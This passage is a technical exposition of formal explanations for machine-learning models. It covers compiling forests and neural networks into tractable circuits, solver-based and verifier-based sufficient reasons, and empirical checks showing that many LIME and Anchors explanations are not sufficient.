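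A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) counts these votes with a sorting network, a circuit built from many small comparators. Each comparator takes two yes/no signals and outputs their OR and their AND. If only one signal is yes, the yes comes out on the OR side, so the network moves all the yes votes to the top. The kth output from the top is then yes exactly when at least k trees voted yes.

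With more than two classes, whether a class wins depends on its rivals' votes as well as its own, so Ji and Darwiche compare it with each rival. If there are n trees, class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when the number of trees that vote for i plus the number that do not vote for j is at least n. A sorting network can check this too.

These circuits are quick to build. For forests of 1,000 trees, each at most four levels deep, the slowest of 19 datasets took 323.9 seconds and produced 3.8 million nodes. But the circuits lack the structure that makes explanations easy to compute. Ji and Darwiche obtain that structure by replacing each comparator's simple OR and AND with operations that combine entire decision diagrams. These operations remove questions about values that an earlier test on the same path has already excluded. They have no useful bound on how long this takes,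 so the evidence on running time comes from experiments. The figures in this table are averages per class.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes, simple circuit | Nodes, tractable version | Seconds, tractable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xd6 | 9 | 100 | 2,318 | 43 | 1.7 |
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 |
| Thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 |
| Waveform | 21 | 9 | 551 | 341,053 | 156 |
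| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |

The number of trees is a poor guide to how hard a classifier is to compile. A hundred trees for the Xd6 dataset compute a very simple function, while nine trees for Waveform need hundreds of thousands of nodes. The tractable version handled at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 datasets.

Once a forest has been compiled into a tractable circuit, listing every sufficient reason usually takes a fraction of a second. The main exception was Ionosphere, where each decision had 761 sufficient reasons on average and listing them took 77 seconds. On every dataset, changing fewer than two features was enough on average to reverse a decision. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solver-based methods can handle more trees, although they normally compute only one explanation at a time.

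### Compiling a neuron by hand

An artificial neuron with a step activation multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Naive Bayes does the same kind of calculation if one adds the logarithms of the odds instead of multiplying the odds, so Chan and Darwiche's method also works for these neurons.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a neuron with yes/no inputs A, B and C that outputs yes if

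1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

After A and B, there are four possible running totals.

| A | B | Total so far | Output if C is 0 | Output if C is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.10 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1.15 | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | yes | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

The two middle rows again make the same decisions, so they can share a node that tests C. Any total from 0.52 up to 1.57 would lead to that node. The finished diagram has four decision nodes, and the neuron computes

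(A AND B) OR (exactly one of A and B, AND NOT C)

In the worst case, the diagram for a neuron with n inputs needs O(2ⁿᐟ²) nodes, just like naive Bayes. The bound is much better if the weights and the threshold are integers. If W is the sum of their absolute values, every running total is an integer between −W and W, so each level has at most 2W + 1 different totals. The diagram therefore has O(nW) nodes and takes O(nW) time to build.

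In practice, weights are seldom whole numbers, so this bound requires the simplification described in the previous section. Multiplying by 10 and cutting off the decimals turns the example into 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which makes the same eight decisions as the original. Cutting off the decimals without multiplying first leaves A − C ≥ 0, which changes two of the eight decisions. Each additional decimal place kept makes W about ten times larger, and the bound grows with it.

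Shi and colleagues tested this trade-off on a single neuron that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. It had 256 inputs, one for each pixel of a 16-by-16 image. Keeping two digits of each weight gave an accuracy of 98.6%, and keeping only one lowered it to about 97.8%. With five digits, all ten attempts to compile the neuron ran out of memory.

### From neurons to a network

If all neurons in a network have step activations and the network's inputs are yes/no, every signal inside it is also yes/no. The neurons' circuits therefore fit together as described in the previous section.

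The combined circuit may not be tractable, even if all its parts are. Suppose one neuron computes A OR B, another computes A AND B, and a third outputs yes if the first is on and the second is off. The combined circuit is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). Both sides of the middle AND contain A and B, so the circuit isn't decomposable. The circuit (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B) is equivalent, and it is both decomposable and deterministic.

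Shi and colleagues automate this kind of conversion by building a sentential decision diagram (SDD) gate by gate. Each step takes time proportional to the product of the sizes of the two SDDs it combines, but a long series of steps can produce an exponentially large result.

In 2020, they used this method on a small convolutional network, which moves small filters across an image. The network distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels with 98.74% accuracy. A three-by-three filter reduced each image to a seven-by-seven grid, a two-by-two filter reduced that to three by three, and a final neuron made the decision. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible images of this size, but the SDD had only 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Small filters help because each neuron in the first layer reads only nine pixels and is easy to compile exactly.

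Shi and colleagues used explanations to fool the network for which three white pixels were enough to guarantee the answer "zero". Because that explanation proves that the other pixels don't matter, an attacker can change them without changing the answer. The researchers kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest of the image so that it looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. They also did the reverse, using an explanation for "one" made up of dark patches on the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

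The circuit also showed which pixels the network never uses. Some were along the right and bottom edges, which the filters did not reach. A block closer to the middle was also unused, because the final decision did not depend on the only filter that covered those pixels.

The size of the circuit depends on what the network has learned as well as on its design. In the earlier comparison of robustness, both networks had the same design and learned to tell the digits one and two apart, but they started from different random weights. The first was 98.18% accurate and had an SDD of 1,298 nodes, while the second was 96.93% accurate and had an SDD of 203 nodes. Across all possible images, reversing a decision took an average of 11.77 pixel changes for the first network and 3.62 for the second. The averages for real test images were lower, at 4.47 and 2.61.

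### What has to change before a network can be compiled

Shi and colleagues trained the digit network with sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, and replaced these with steps before compiling it. For totals of −0.1 and 0.1, a sigmoid neuron outputs about 0.475 and 0.525, while a step neuron outputs 0 and 1. The two versions of the network can therefore make different decisions, and the proofs hold only for the version with steps. This is not a problem if people use that version, but its explanations may be false for the original.

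Turning grey pixels into black or white ones has a similar effect. In a decision tree, the intervals follow the model's own thresholds, so they preserve every decision. A neural network has no such thresholds for its inputs, so a network that took grey pixels as input might have made different decisions for two shades that both become white.

Ordinary networks often use ReLU activations, which output a neuron's weighted total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Even with yes/no inputs, a ReLU neuron that computes 1.15A + 0.95B can output 0, 0.95, 1.15 or 2.10. The final decision is still a Boolean function of the inputs, but one can no longer build its circuit by treating each neuron as a single yes/no output.

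Some researchers have limited what they compile. *BDD4BNN* (2021) builds decision diagrams for binarized neural networks over a chosen region of the inputs, so its results apply only to that region. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) works on better diagrams for individual step neurons and uses them to verify networks.

Two papers from 2026 instead start with models that are Boolean by design. In the network from *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, every neuron has at most two possible values when the inputs are yes/no, so one can read the network as a circuit. In experiments on logical formulas, ordinary networks of comparable size were slightly more accurate. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* reverses the direction of the other methods by learning a Boolean circuit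 from data and then turning it into a ReLU network that makes the same decisions on all yes/no inputs. One can train that network further, but it is then no longer guaranteed to match the circuit. Neither approach compiles an already trained conventional network.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that solver-based methods scale better than compilation, because finding one exception is an easier problem than counting them all.

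## Can the guarantee be had without compiling the model?

A tractable circuit makes it easy to prove that a set of features is sufficient, but a solver can also prove it. One can write the model as a list of constraints, add the conditions that the named features keep their values and that the class is different, and give the list to the solver. Any solution is an exception. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the set is sufficient.

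Ignatiev and colleagues, who introduced this method, require only that the model can be written as constraints and that a solver can decide whether constraints of that kind have a solution. A SAT solver handles yes/no variables, an SMT solver adds arithmetic, and a mixed-integer solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### Writing the model as constraints

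The admissions classifier multiplies odds, so it adds their logarithms. With 1 for a feature that the applicant has and 0 for one that the applicant lacks, the whole model becomes one inequality. It admits an applicant exactly when

5.38W + 2.23F + 1.33E + 5.57G ≥ 8.68

To test whether {W, F} is sufficient for an admission, one asks the solver for values with W = 1, F = 1 and a total below 8.68. It returns E = 0 and G = 0, with a total of 7.61. This is the rejected applicant + + − −, so {W, F} is not sufficient. For {W, G}, the total can't fall below 10.95, so the solver reports that no solution exists, which means {W, G} is sufficient.

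The features don't have to be yes/no questions. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that takes two whole numbers and outputs class 2 only if both are zero or less. For the instance (3, 2), the output is class 1, and either number alone is a sufficient reason. The feature space is infinite, but a solver that can reason about whole numbers immediately proves that each reason is sufficient.

Constraints can also describe ordinary neural networks. A ReLU neuron outputs x = max(a, 0), where a is its weighted total. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use a standard encoding that gives each neuron a switch z, which is 0 or 1. If a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the neuron becomes

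x ≥ a,  x ≥ 0,  x ≤ a − l(1 − z),  x ≤ u·z

When z is 1, the first and third constraints force x to equal a. When z is 0, the second and fourth force x to be 0. The encoding therefore describes the neuron exactly, whereas the digit network that Shi and colleagues compiled had to use step activations and black-or-white pixels. The switches make the problem hard because a network with 100 hidden neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of switch positions. A good solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but it isn't guaranteed to.

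### Dropping features one at a time

The deletion algorithm turns these yes/no answers into a sufficient reason. It starts with all the instance's values fixed and frees one feature at a time. After each step, the solver searches for an exception. The feature stays free unless the solver finds one, in which case the algorithm fixes it again.

For the applicant + + + +, freeing the features in the order W, F, E, G gives this result.

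| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Lowest possible total | Exception | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | F, E, G | 9.13 | none | W stays free |
| F | E, G | 6.90 | − − + + | the algorithm fixes F again |
| E | F, G | 7.80 | − + − + | the algorithm fixes E again |
| G | F, E | 3.56 | − + + − | the algorithm fixes G again |

The sufficient reason is {F, E, G}. As with the decision diagram, testing F and E first gives {W, G} instead.

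Either way, the algorithm makes four solver calls, one for each feature. It never has to retest a feature it kept, because freed features stay free, so any exception it found earlier still exists.

The same procedure works for a model that predicts a number instead of a class. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The solver then looks for an input whose output differs by more than that.

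Computer scientists had studied this kind of problem long before it arose in machine learning. A contradictory set of constraints often contains a smaller contradictory set, and finding it helps engineers locate a fault in a design. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a contradictory set in which removing any one constraint ends the contradiction.

Marques-Silva shows that sufficient reasons are a special case. The model and the requirement that the class be different are "hard" constraints, which always stay. The instance's values, such as W = 1, are "soft" constraints, which can be removed. Together, these constraints contradict each other, because the instance can't receive a class other than its own. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of soft constraints that still contradicts the hard ones. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of soft constraints whose removal ends the contradiction.

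Explanation software can therefore reuse existing algorithms. One of them, MARCO, lists both sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. It repeatedly picks a set of features that it hasn't yet ruled out and tests whether the set is sufficient. If it is, MARCO shrinks it to a sufficient reason and rules out every set that contains this reason. If not, MARCO adds features until adding any other would make the set sufficient. The features left out form a contrastive explanation, and MARCO rules out every subset of the enlarged set.

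### Finding the shortest explanation

The deletion algorithm may return {F, E, G} even though {W, G} is shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues give a second algorithm that always finds a shortest sufficient reason. It uses the fact that for every exception, a sufficient set must contain at least one of the features that the exception changed.

For + + + +, the algorithm first tests the empty set. Suppose the solver returns the rejected applicant − + + −, who differs in W and G. Any sufficient set must then include W or G, so the algorithm tries {W}. The solver returns + + − −, so the set must also include E or G. The smallest set that meets both conditions is {G}, but − + − + is an exception, so the set must also include W or E. No single feature meets all three conditions, so every sufficient set has at least two features. The algorithm tries {W, G} and finds no exception, so it stops with a sufficient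 set of the smallest possible size.

Four calls were enough here, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features. The problem is harder than checking one set because it combines a search over sets of at most k features with a check that every input with those feature values gets the same class. This puts the general problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᴾ), one level above the problems that a single solver call can settle.

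Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarize complexity results that Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, although finding some sufficient reason for a tree takes only polynomial time. For neural networks, finding a shortest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Finding a shortest contrastive explanation is easier, since it takes polynomial time for a decision tree and is NP-hard for a neural network.

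### Many models don't need a solver

For several families of models, a simple shortcut can replace the solver. The table follows Marques-Silva's two overviews.

| Model | Finding one sufficient reason | How to check a set of features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | polynomial time | look for a path to another class that fits the fixed values |
| Naive Bayes and other linear classifiers | polynomial time | give each free feature its least favourable value |
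| Monotonic classifiers | polynomial time | run the model with all free features at their lowest, then at their highest |
| d-DNNF circuits | polynomial time | condition the circuit and test it |
| Decision lists and random forests | hard in general | SAT solver |
| Boosted trees | hard in general | SMT solver, more recently MaxSAT |
| Neural networks | hard in general | mixed-integer or SMT solver, or a specialized verifier |

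MaxSAT solvers look for a solution that satisfies as many of the soft constraints as possible.

Naive Bayes is the clearest example of getting the guarantee without compilation. Shih and colleagues proved that compiling such a classifier is NP-hard, but explaining one of its decisions takes little more than addition. The applicant + + + + has a total of 14.51, 5.83 above the threshold. Freeing a feature can reduce the total by that feature's weight, so a set of features can vary safely if their weights add up to at most 5.83. F and E weigh 3.56 combined, so they can vary together. W weighs 5.38, so it can vary alone but not with E.

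Even the shortest explanation is easy to find for a linear classifier with yes/no features. Freeing the features from lightest to heaviest frees as many as possible. E and F fit within the 5.83, but adding W would bring the sum to 8.94, so the shortest explanation is {W, G}.

For the harder families, worst-case results can be too pessimistic. Marques-Silva compares this to the simplex algorithm, which solves planning and logistics problems every day although its worst-case running time is exponential. Solvers have computed explanations for random forests and boosted trees of practical size, but their results on neural networks are much weaker.

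### Paying once or paying for each question

A solver works from constraints that take up about as much space as the model itself, so this approach can't fail before the first question, as compilation can. Shi and colleagues tried ten times to compile a single neuron with five-digit weights and ran out of memory every time, although a solver can represent that neuron as one linear inequality.

The solver route also works better under a time limit, because a circuit can't be used to produce explanations until it is finished. If time runs out before the deletion algorithm finishes, the features that are still fixed form a sufficient set, though perhaps a larger one than necessary.

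The disadvantage is that the solver has to run again for every decision. A bank that explains a million loan decisions, each with 20 features, needs 20 million solver calls, and nobody can tell in advance how long the slowest will take. With a circuit, the slow step is compilation, which happens only once.

Circuits are also better for computing exact precision, average robustness and exact SHAP scores, which all depend on counting. Counting exceptions with a solver would mean excluding each exception found and calling the solver again. For the two-feature rule over 50 features that held 95% of the time, this would take about 14 trillion calls.

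Marques-Silva considers the main drawback of compilation to be the limited size of the models that can be compiled. I think compilation makes sense for a small model that stays in use for years and about which people ask many different questions, but a solver is more realistic for a large forest or a model that is retrained every week.

### Neural networks over the whole feature space

There has been some progress since 2019 in the speed of computing plain sufficient reasons for neural networks, so Marques-Silva's verdict of no observable improvement is harsh. Gomes and colleagues keep the full guarantee and try to minimize solver work. Before each solver call, they run a quick calculation that passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value.

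In their small example, a network has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Its two hidden neurons compute max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The output for class A is the sum of these two values, and the output for class B is the first minus the second. For the instance (0.7, 0.2), the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts A.

Suppose x₁ stays at 0.7 while x₂ varies. The first hidden neuron then lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. Adding and subtracting these ranges puts the output for A between 1.1 and 1.7 and the output for B between 0.4 and 1.0. The output for A is higher whatever x₂ is, so x₂ can stay free without a call to the solver.

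Fixing x₂ at 0.2 and freeing x₁ instead gives ranges of 0.2 to 1.4 for A and −0.3 to 0.9 for B. Because the ranges overlap, they don't show whether x₁ can be left out of the explanation. The calculation treats the two hidden neurons as independent, so its ranges can include combinations that no input produces. The solver has to settle the question, and here it would find that A and B tie when x₁ is 0.1, so x₁ has to stay.

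The ranges still help when the solver has to run. If they show that a neuron's total is always positive or never positive, its switch has only one possible position and can be removed from the constraints. This removed 32% to 68% of the switches, depending on the network.

The method returns the same explanations as the original algorithm. The table gives the average time per explanation, calculated from the total times Gomes and colleagues report.

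| Dataset | Features | Layers × neurons | Original method, seconds | With range calculation, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 6 × 8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Digits | 64 | 3 × 8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Digits | 64 | 6 × 12 | 19.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 × 8 | 72.8 | 122.2 |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 × 8 | 458.5 | 125.7 |

The largest saving was 89%, for the six-layer digits network, but the method was slower than the original on many of the smaller networks. All these networks are tiny, since none has many more than 100 neurons and even the ones for MNIST have fewer than 10,000 weights. The results therefore weaken Marques-Silva's verdict but do not refute it.

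### Sufficient within a set distance

Most recent work on larger networks requires less. It asks only that a set of features be sufficient for inputs close to the instance v:

for every x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

For images, ‖x − v‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel. The pixels in S keep their exact values, and every other pixel may become lighter or darker by at most ε.

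The admissions classifier shows how much the choice of radius can change an explanation. Let the distance between two applicants be the number of features in which they differ. Every applicant at distance 1 from + + + + gets in, so within a radius of 1 the empty set is sufficient and there is nothing to explain. Five applicants at distance 2 are rejected, one for each contrastive explanation, and within a radius of 2 the sufficient reasons are the same three as for the whole feature space.

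The restriction is useful because it turns the problem into robustness verification, which researchers have studied intensively. An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from the instance but gets a different class. A network is robust at an instance if it has no adversarial example within distance ε, so the empty set is sufficient within that distance. Checking any other set S is the same test with the features in S held fixed. Existing tools for verifying robustness can therefore check explanations, and finding a sufficient reason takes about as many robustness checks as there are features.

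In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva show that a generalized form of hitting-set duality also links explanations and adversarial examples over the whole feature space, so one can compute either from the other.

The restricted guarantee is still a proof, unlike LIME's fit to a sample of nearby points. But it does not hold over the "entire feature space", as Ignatiev had required for an explanation to be trustworthy. For example, it does not cover an image in which one pixel not named in the explanation changes from black to white.

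VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett presented in 2023, is the best-known method of this type. It applies the deletion algorithm to the pixels of an image and uses a neural-network verifier to check each step. The order of the pixels matters, as it did for + + + +, and according to Boumazouza and colleagues it strongly affects both the length of the explanation and the running time. VeriX starts with the pixels to which the output is least sensitive, because these are the most likely to stay free. Choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation should reveal.

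A later version, VeriX+, tests pixels in batches. If a whole batch can vary without changing the class, VeriX+ frees all of its pixels with one call. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries again. This gives the same result as testing the pixels one by one, with fewer calls.

### Proving it on a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each check by replacing the network with a smaller one. The method merges neurons that behave alike on the inputs being checked, such as several neurons whose outputs are all close to 1. Merging introduces errors, so the smaller network outputs a range for each class that is guaranteed to contain the original network's output. If the range for the predicted class is entirely above all the others, the set of features is also sufficient for the original network.

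If the ranges overlap, there may be an actual exception, or the overlap may just be error from merging, so the algorithm takes a possible exception from the small network and runs it through the original one. If the class changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If not, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time, until it reaches a proof or is back at the full network.

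The toy example has three inputs and three hidden neurons. With only the third input fixed, the full merger gives a score range of 17 to 59 for the winning class and 4 to 28 for the other. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. After the algorithm separates one of the three neurons, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, so the third input alone is sufficient for the decision.

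This method keeps the restricted guarantee. It ends with the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm, which is sufficient and minimal within distance ε. Bassan and colleagues averaged the running time over 100 images from each of three datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They also compared explanation lengths when both methods had to stop early.

| Dataset | Pixels | Full network, seconds | With merging, seconds | Explanation at time limit, full network | Explanation at time limit, with merging |
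|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 208 | 122 | 409 pixels | 204 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 pixels | 308 pixels |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 pixels | 231 pixels |

Explaining one traffic sign still takes almost three hours. Anchors took 0.1 to 1.2 seconds per image in the same tests, but most of its explanations were not sufficient.

The distances are also very small. Bassan and colleagues use ε = 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, each pixel can change by at most two of the 255 steps between black and white. For CIFAR-10 they use 0.001 because the network was not very robust. Neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image differ by about 0.004, so the CIFAR-10 proof covers other numerical inputs that the network could receive, but no other 8-bit image.

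### Freeing many pixels at once with FAME

Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, doesn't need an order. It frees many pixels in a single step, which is risky because pixels that can be freed safely one at a time may change the decision when freed together. For + + + +, one can free either W or G alone without affecting the decision, but freeing both allows − + + −, whom the classifier rejects.

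FAME deals with this by calculating a threshold for each rival class. It uses a fast approximation of the network to find an upper bound on how much each freed pixel could help each rival. As long as a rival's upper bounds add up to no more than its threshold, that rival can't win, however the freed pixels interact.

In an example from the paper, two rival classes have budgets of 10 and 20, and three pixels have the following costs.

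| Pixel | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees pixel 3 first, because it has the smallest share, and then pixel 1. The totals are now 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 would raise the first total to 12 and exceed the budget, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation.

The approximation is poor when every pixel can vary at once, so FAME first assumes that only a few do. After freeing some pixels, it recalculates the approximation under these narrower conditions and often finds that it can free more. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to two steps out of 255, a single round freed fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476, which still left more than half of the image in the explanation, and took about 32 minutes per image on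 a data-centre graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the complete procedure, which adds a final check of individual pixels, freed an average of 241 pixels across the full dataset.

These explanations are sufficient within the set distance, but FAME weakens the guarantee that they are minimal. "Minimal" here means only that FAME's approximation can't prove that another pixel can be freed, though an exact verifier might. On the ResNet, the exact methods ran out of time or memory, so nobody knows how many of the remaining pixels are unnecessary.

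On smaller networks, one can compare FAME's explanations with minimal ones. For a convolutional network on MNIST, FAME's explanations averaged 122 pixels, and running VeriX+ on them reduced this to 114. VeriX+ alone took ten times as long as FAME, and its explanations averaged 160 pixels. They were minimal, but a minimal set can still be long. FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four small networks in the comparison, though its explanations were slightly longer on one of them.

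### Choosing a network that is easier to explain

A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the outputs. It resembles the admissions classifier's weighted sum, except that each feature contributes through a curve instead of a fixed weight. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find a shortest sufficient reason, which is infeasible for ordinary networks.

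The idea is the same as for naive Bayes. For each feature, a verifier computes limits on how far the feature's contribution could move towards the opposite decision within distance ε. These limits only need to be narrow enough to rank the features. The algorithm frees the features with the smallest effect first. Because the features are in order, it can find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the list, so 30 features take about five checks of the whole model instead of 30.

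On a breast cancer dataset, the new method's shortest explanations had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds to compute. The ordinary deletion algorithm took more than ten minutes and returned over 16 features, even when it tested the least sensitive features first. On the FICO HELOC credit dataset, the new method was slower, at 318 seconds against 146 or 250 for deletion, depending on the order in which deletion tested the features. However, the new method's explanations had 5.6 features instead of 15.6 or 9.5.

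This is a stronger guarantee than minimality, though it still holds only within distance ε. However, one has to choose this type of model before training, so the method can't explain an existing ordinary network.

### The size of these networks

The table shows what each method proves about neural networks and how large the networks in the experiments were. The weight counts are sums over the layers listed in the papers.

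| Method | Inputs covered by the proof | Can one drop a feature? | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with range calculation | the whole feature space | no | fewer than 10,000 weights |
| Merging neurons | within 0.001 to 0.01 per pixel | no | about 4 million weights |
| FAME, on the ResNet | within 2/255 per pixel | possibly | just over 100,000 weights |
| Neural additive models | within a set distance | no, and no shorter set exists | one small network per feature |

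The name "ResNet" can be misleading, because ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million weights, more than 200 times as many as the ResNet that FAME explained. Llama 3, the language model that Yu and colleagues explained with Anchors, has 8 billion, about 2,000 times as many as the largest network in the table. The largest language models have more than a trillion.

Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models, but they expect their methods to benefit as verifiers improve. Faster verifiers would shorten each check, but each explanation would still need many checks.

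For models too large to verify, Marques-Silva describes an approach that ignores the model's internals and uses only recorded inputs and decisions, such as the training data. It calls a set of feature values sufficient if every recorded input with those values got the same decision. This is quick to check and works for any model, but the proof covers only the records. If the records contained no applicant like + + + −, "poor grades" would count as a sufficient reason for rejection.

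## How often do heuristic explanations fail when they are checked?

One solver call can determine whether a set of features is sufficient, whichever method produced it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used this test to run the first large check of LIME and Anchors.

Their program, XPlainer, checks explanations of boosted trees. A boosted-tree model has a group of small decision trees for each class. Each tree adds a positive or negative number to its class's score, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

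### A rule for reptiles that also covers toads

The paper's example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree tests a single condition.

| Class | Question | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | yes, −0.055 | no, 0.008 |
| Bird | Feathers? | no, −0.055 | no, −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | no, −0.055 | no, −0.055 |
| Fish | Fins? | no, −0.055 | no, −0.055 |
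| Invertebrate | Backbone? | yes, −0.055 | yes, −0.055 |
| Mammal | Milk? | no, −0.054 | no, −0.054 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | yes, 0.029 | no, −0.044 |

The model correctly classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explains this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". The toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

The table shows that the toad is not the only exception to the rule. None of the seven trees tests for hair or teeth, so half of the rule has no effect on the decision. The rule also covers birds, which have no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but the model classifies any animal with feathers and no milk as a bird. If all answers to the other five questions are equally likely, an animal that fits the rule has only a 3 in 32 chance of being classified as a reptile.

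XPlainer can also repair a failed explanation. It uses the deletion algorithm but tries to free the features outside the rule first, to keep as much of the rule as possible. For the pit viper, it returns "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". Venom can vary because the reptile score would still be the highest, at −0.044.

### Results on five datasets

For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained models with 50 trees per class, each three levels deep. The adult dataset is about who earns more than $50,000 a year, lending is about which loans turn out bad, and german is about credit risk. Recidivism and compas are about reoffending. XPlainer gave every explanation one of three verdicts:

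- **Optimistic** explanations are not sufficient.
- **Pessimistic** explanations are sufficient but contain a feature that one could drop.
- **Realistic** explanations are sufficient reasons.

The user must set how many features LIME returns. For each input, the researchers used the number of features in a sufficient reason that XPlainer had found, and then checked LIME's features as a set.

| Dataset | Inputs | Anchors: optimistic | Pessimistic | Realistic | LIME: optimistic | Pessimistic | Realistic |
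|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

Across all 15,467 inputs, about 64% of Anchors explanations and 61% of LIME explanations were optimistic. Ignatiev later added SHAP to the comparison and found that its explanations were not sufficient in 17% of cases on the lending dataset and in 60% to 86% on the other four.

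LIME failed less often than Anchors on four of the datasets, but it also named more features, so its lower failure rate doesn't show that it is more reliable. On german, Anchors determined the length of its own explanations and named 2.2 features on average, while sufficient reasons had about nine. LIME failed for 85% of the inputs even though it was given a length at which a sufficient set existed.

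### Why lending was different

The lengths of the explanations partly account for the results. The next table compares Anchors with XPlainer, which either repaired each anchor or removed its redundant features.

| Dataset | Features | Average length, Anchors | Average length, sufficient reason | Average length, shortest found | Anchors, seconds | Check, seconds | Repair, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
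| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 8.26 |

Many anchors were too short to be sufficient. On the recidivism dataset, XPlainer never found a sufficient set with fewer than four features, but anchors had 3.3 on average.

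On lending, one or two features usually do determine the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues call the good result there surprising, but Ribeiro and colleagues had already found that in their own model of the same data, an extreme FICO score (a standard US credit score) was enough by itself to determine the prediction. For example, Anchors gave "FICO score of 649 or less" as the rule for a bad loan. When one feature dominates a model like this, sampling finds it easily and the other features can create few exceptions. This probably explains the good result, but it has not been established, because the two teams trained different models.

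Checking an anchor usually took less time than computing it. On every dataset except german, computing, checking and repairing an anchor took less than a second in total. Sampling therefore saved little time on models of this size, although finding a shortest explanation on german took about a minute.

### Counting the exceptions

A rule counts as optimistic whether it has one exception or is wrong half the time. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how often such rules hold. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals can take only two values, because these networks translate exactly into logical formulas. The program ApproxMC3 then estimated how many inputs fit an anchor and how many of those get the same class as the instance. Dividing the second number by the first gives the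 anchor's precision when every possible input counts equally.

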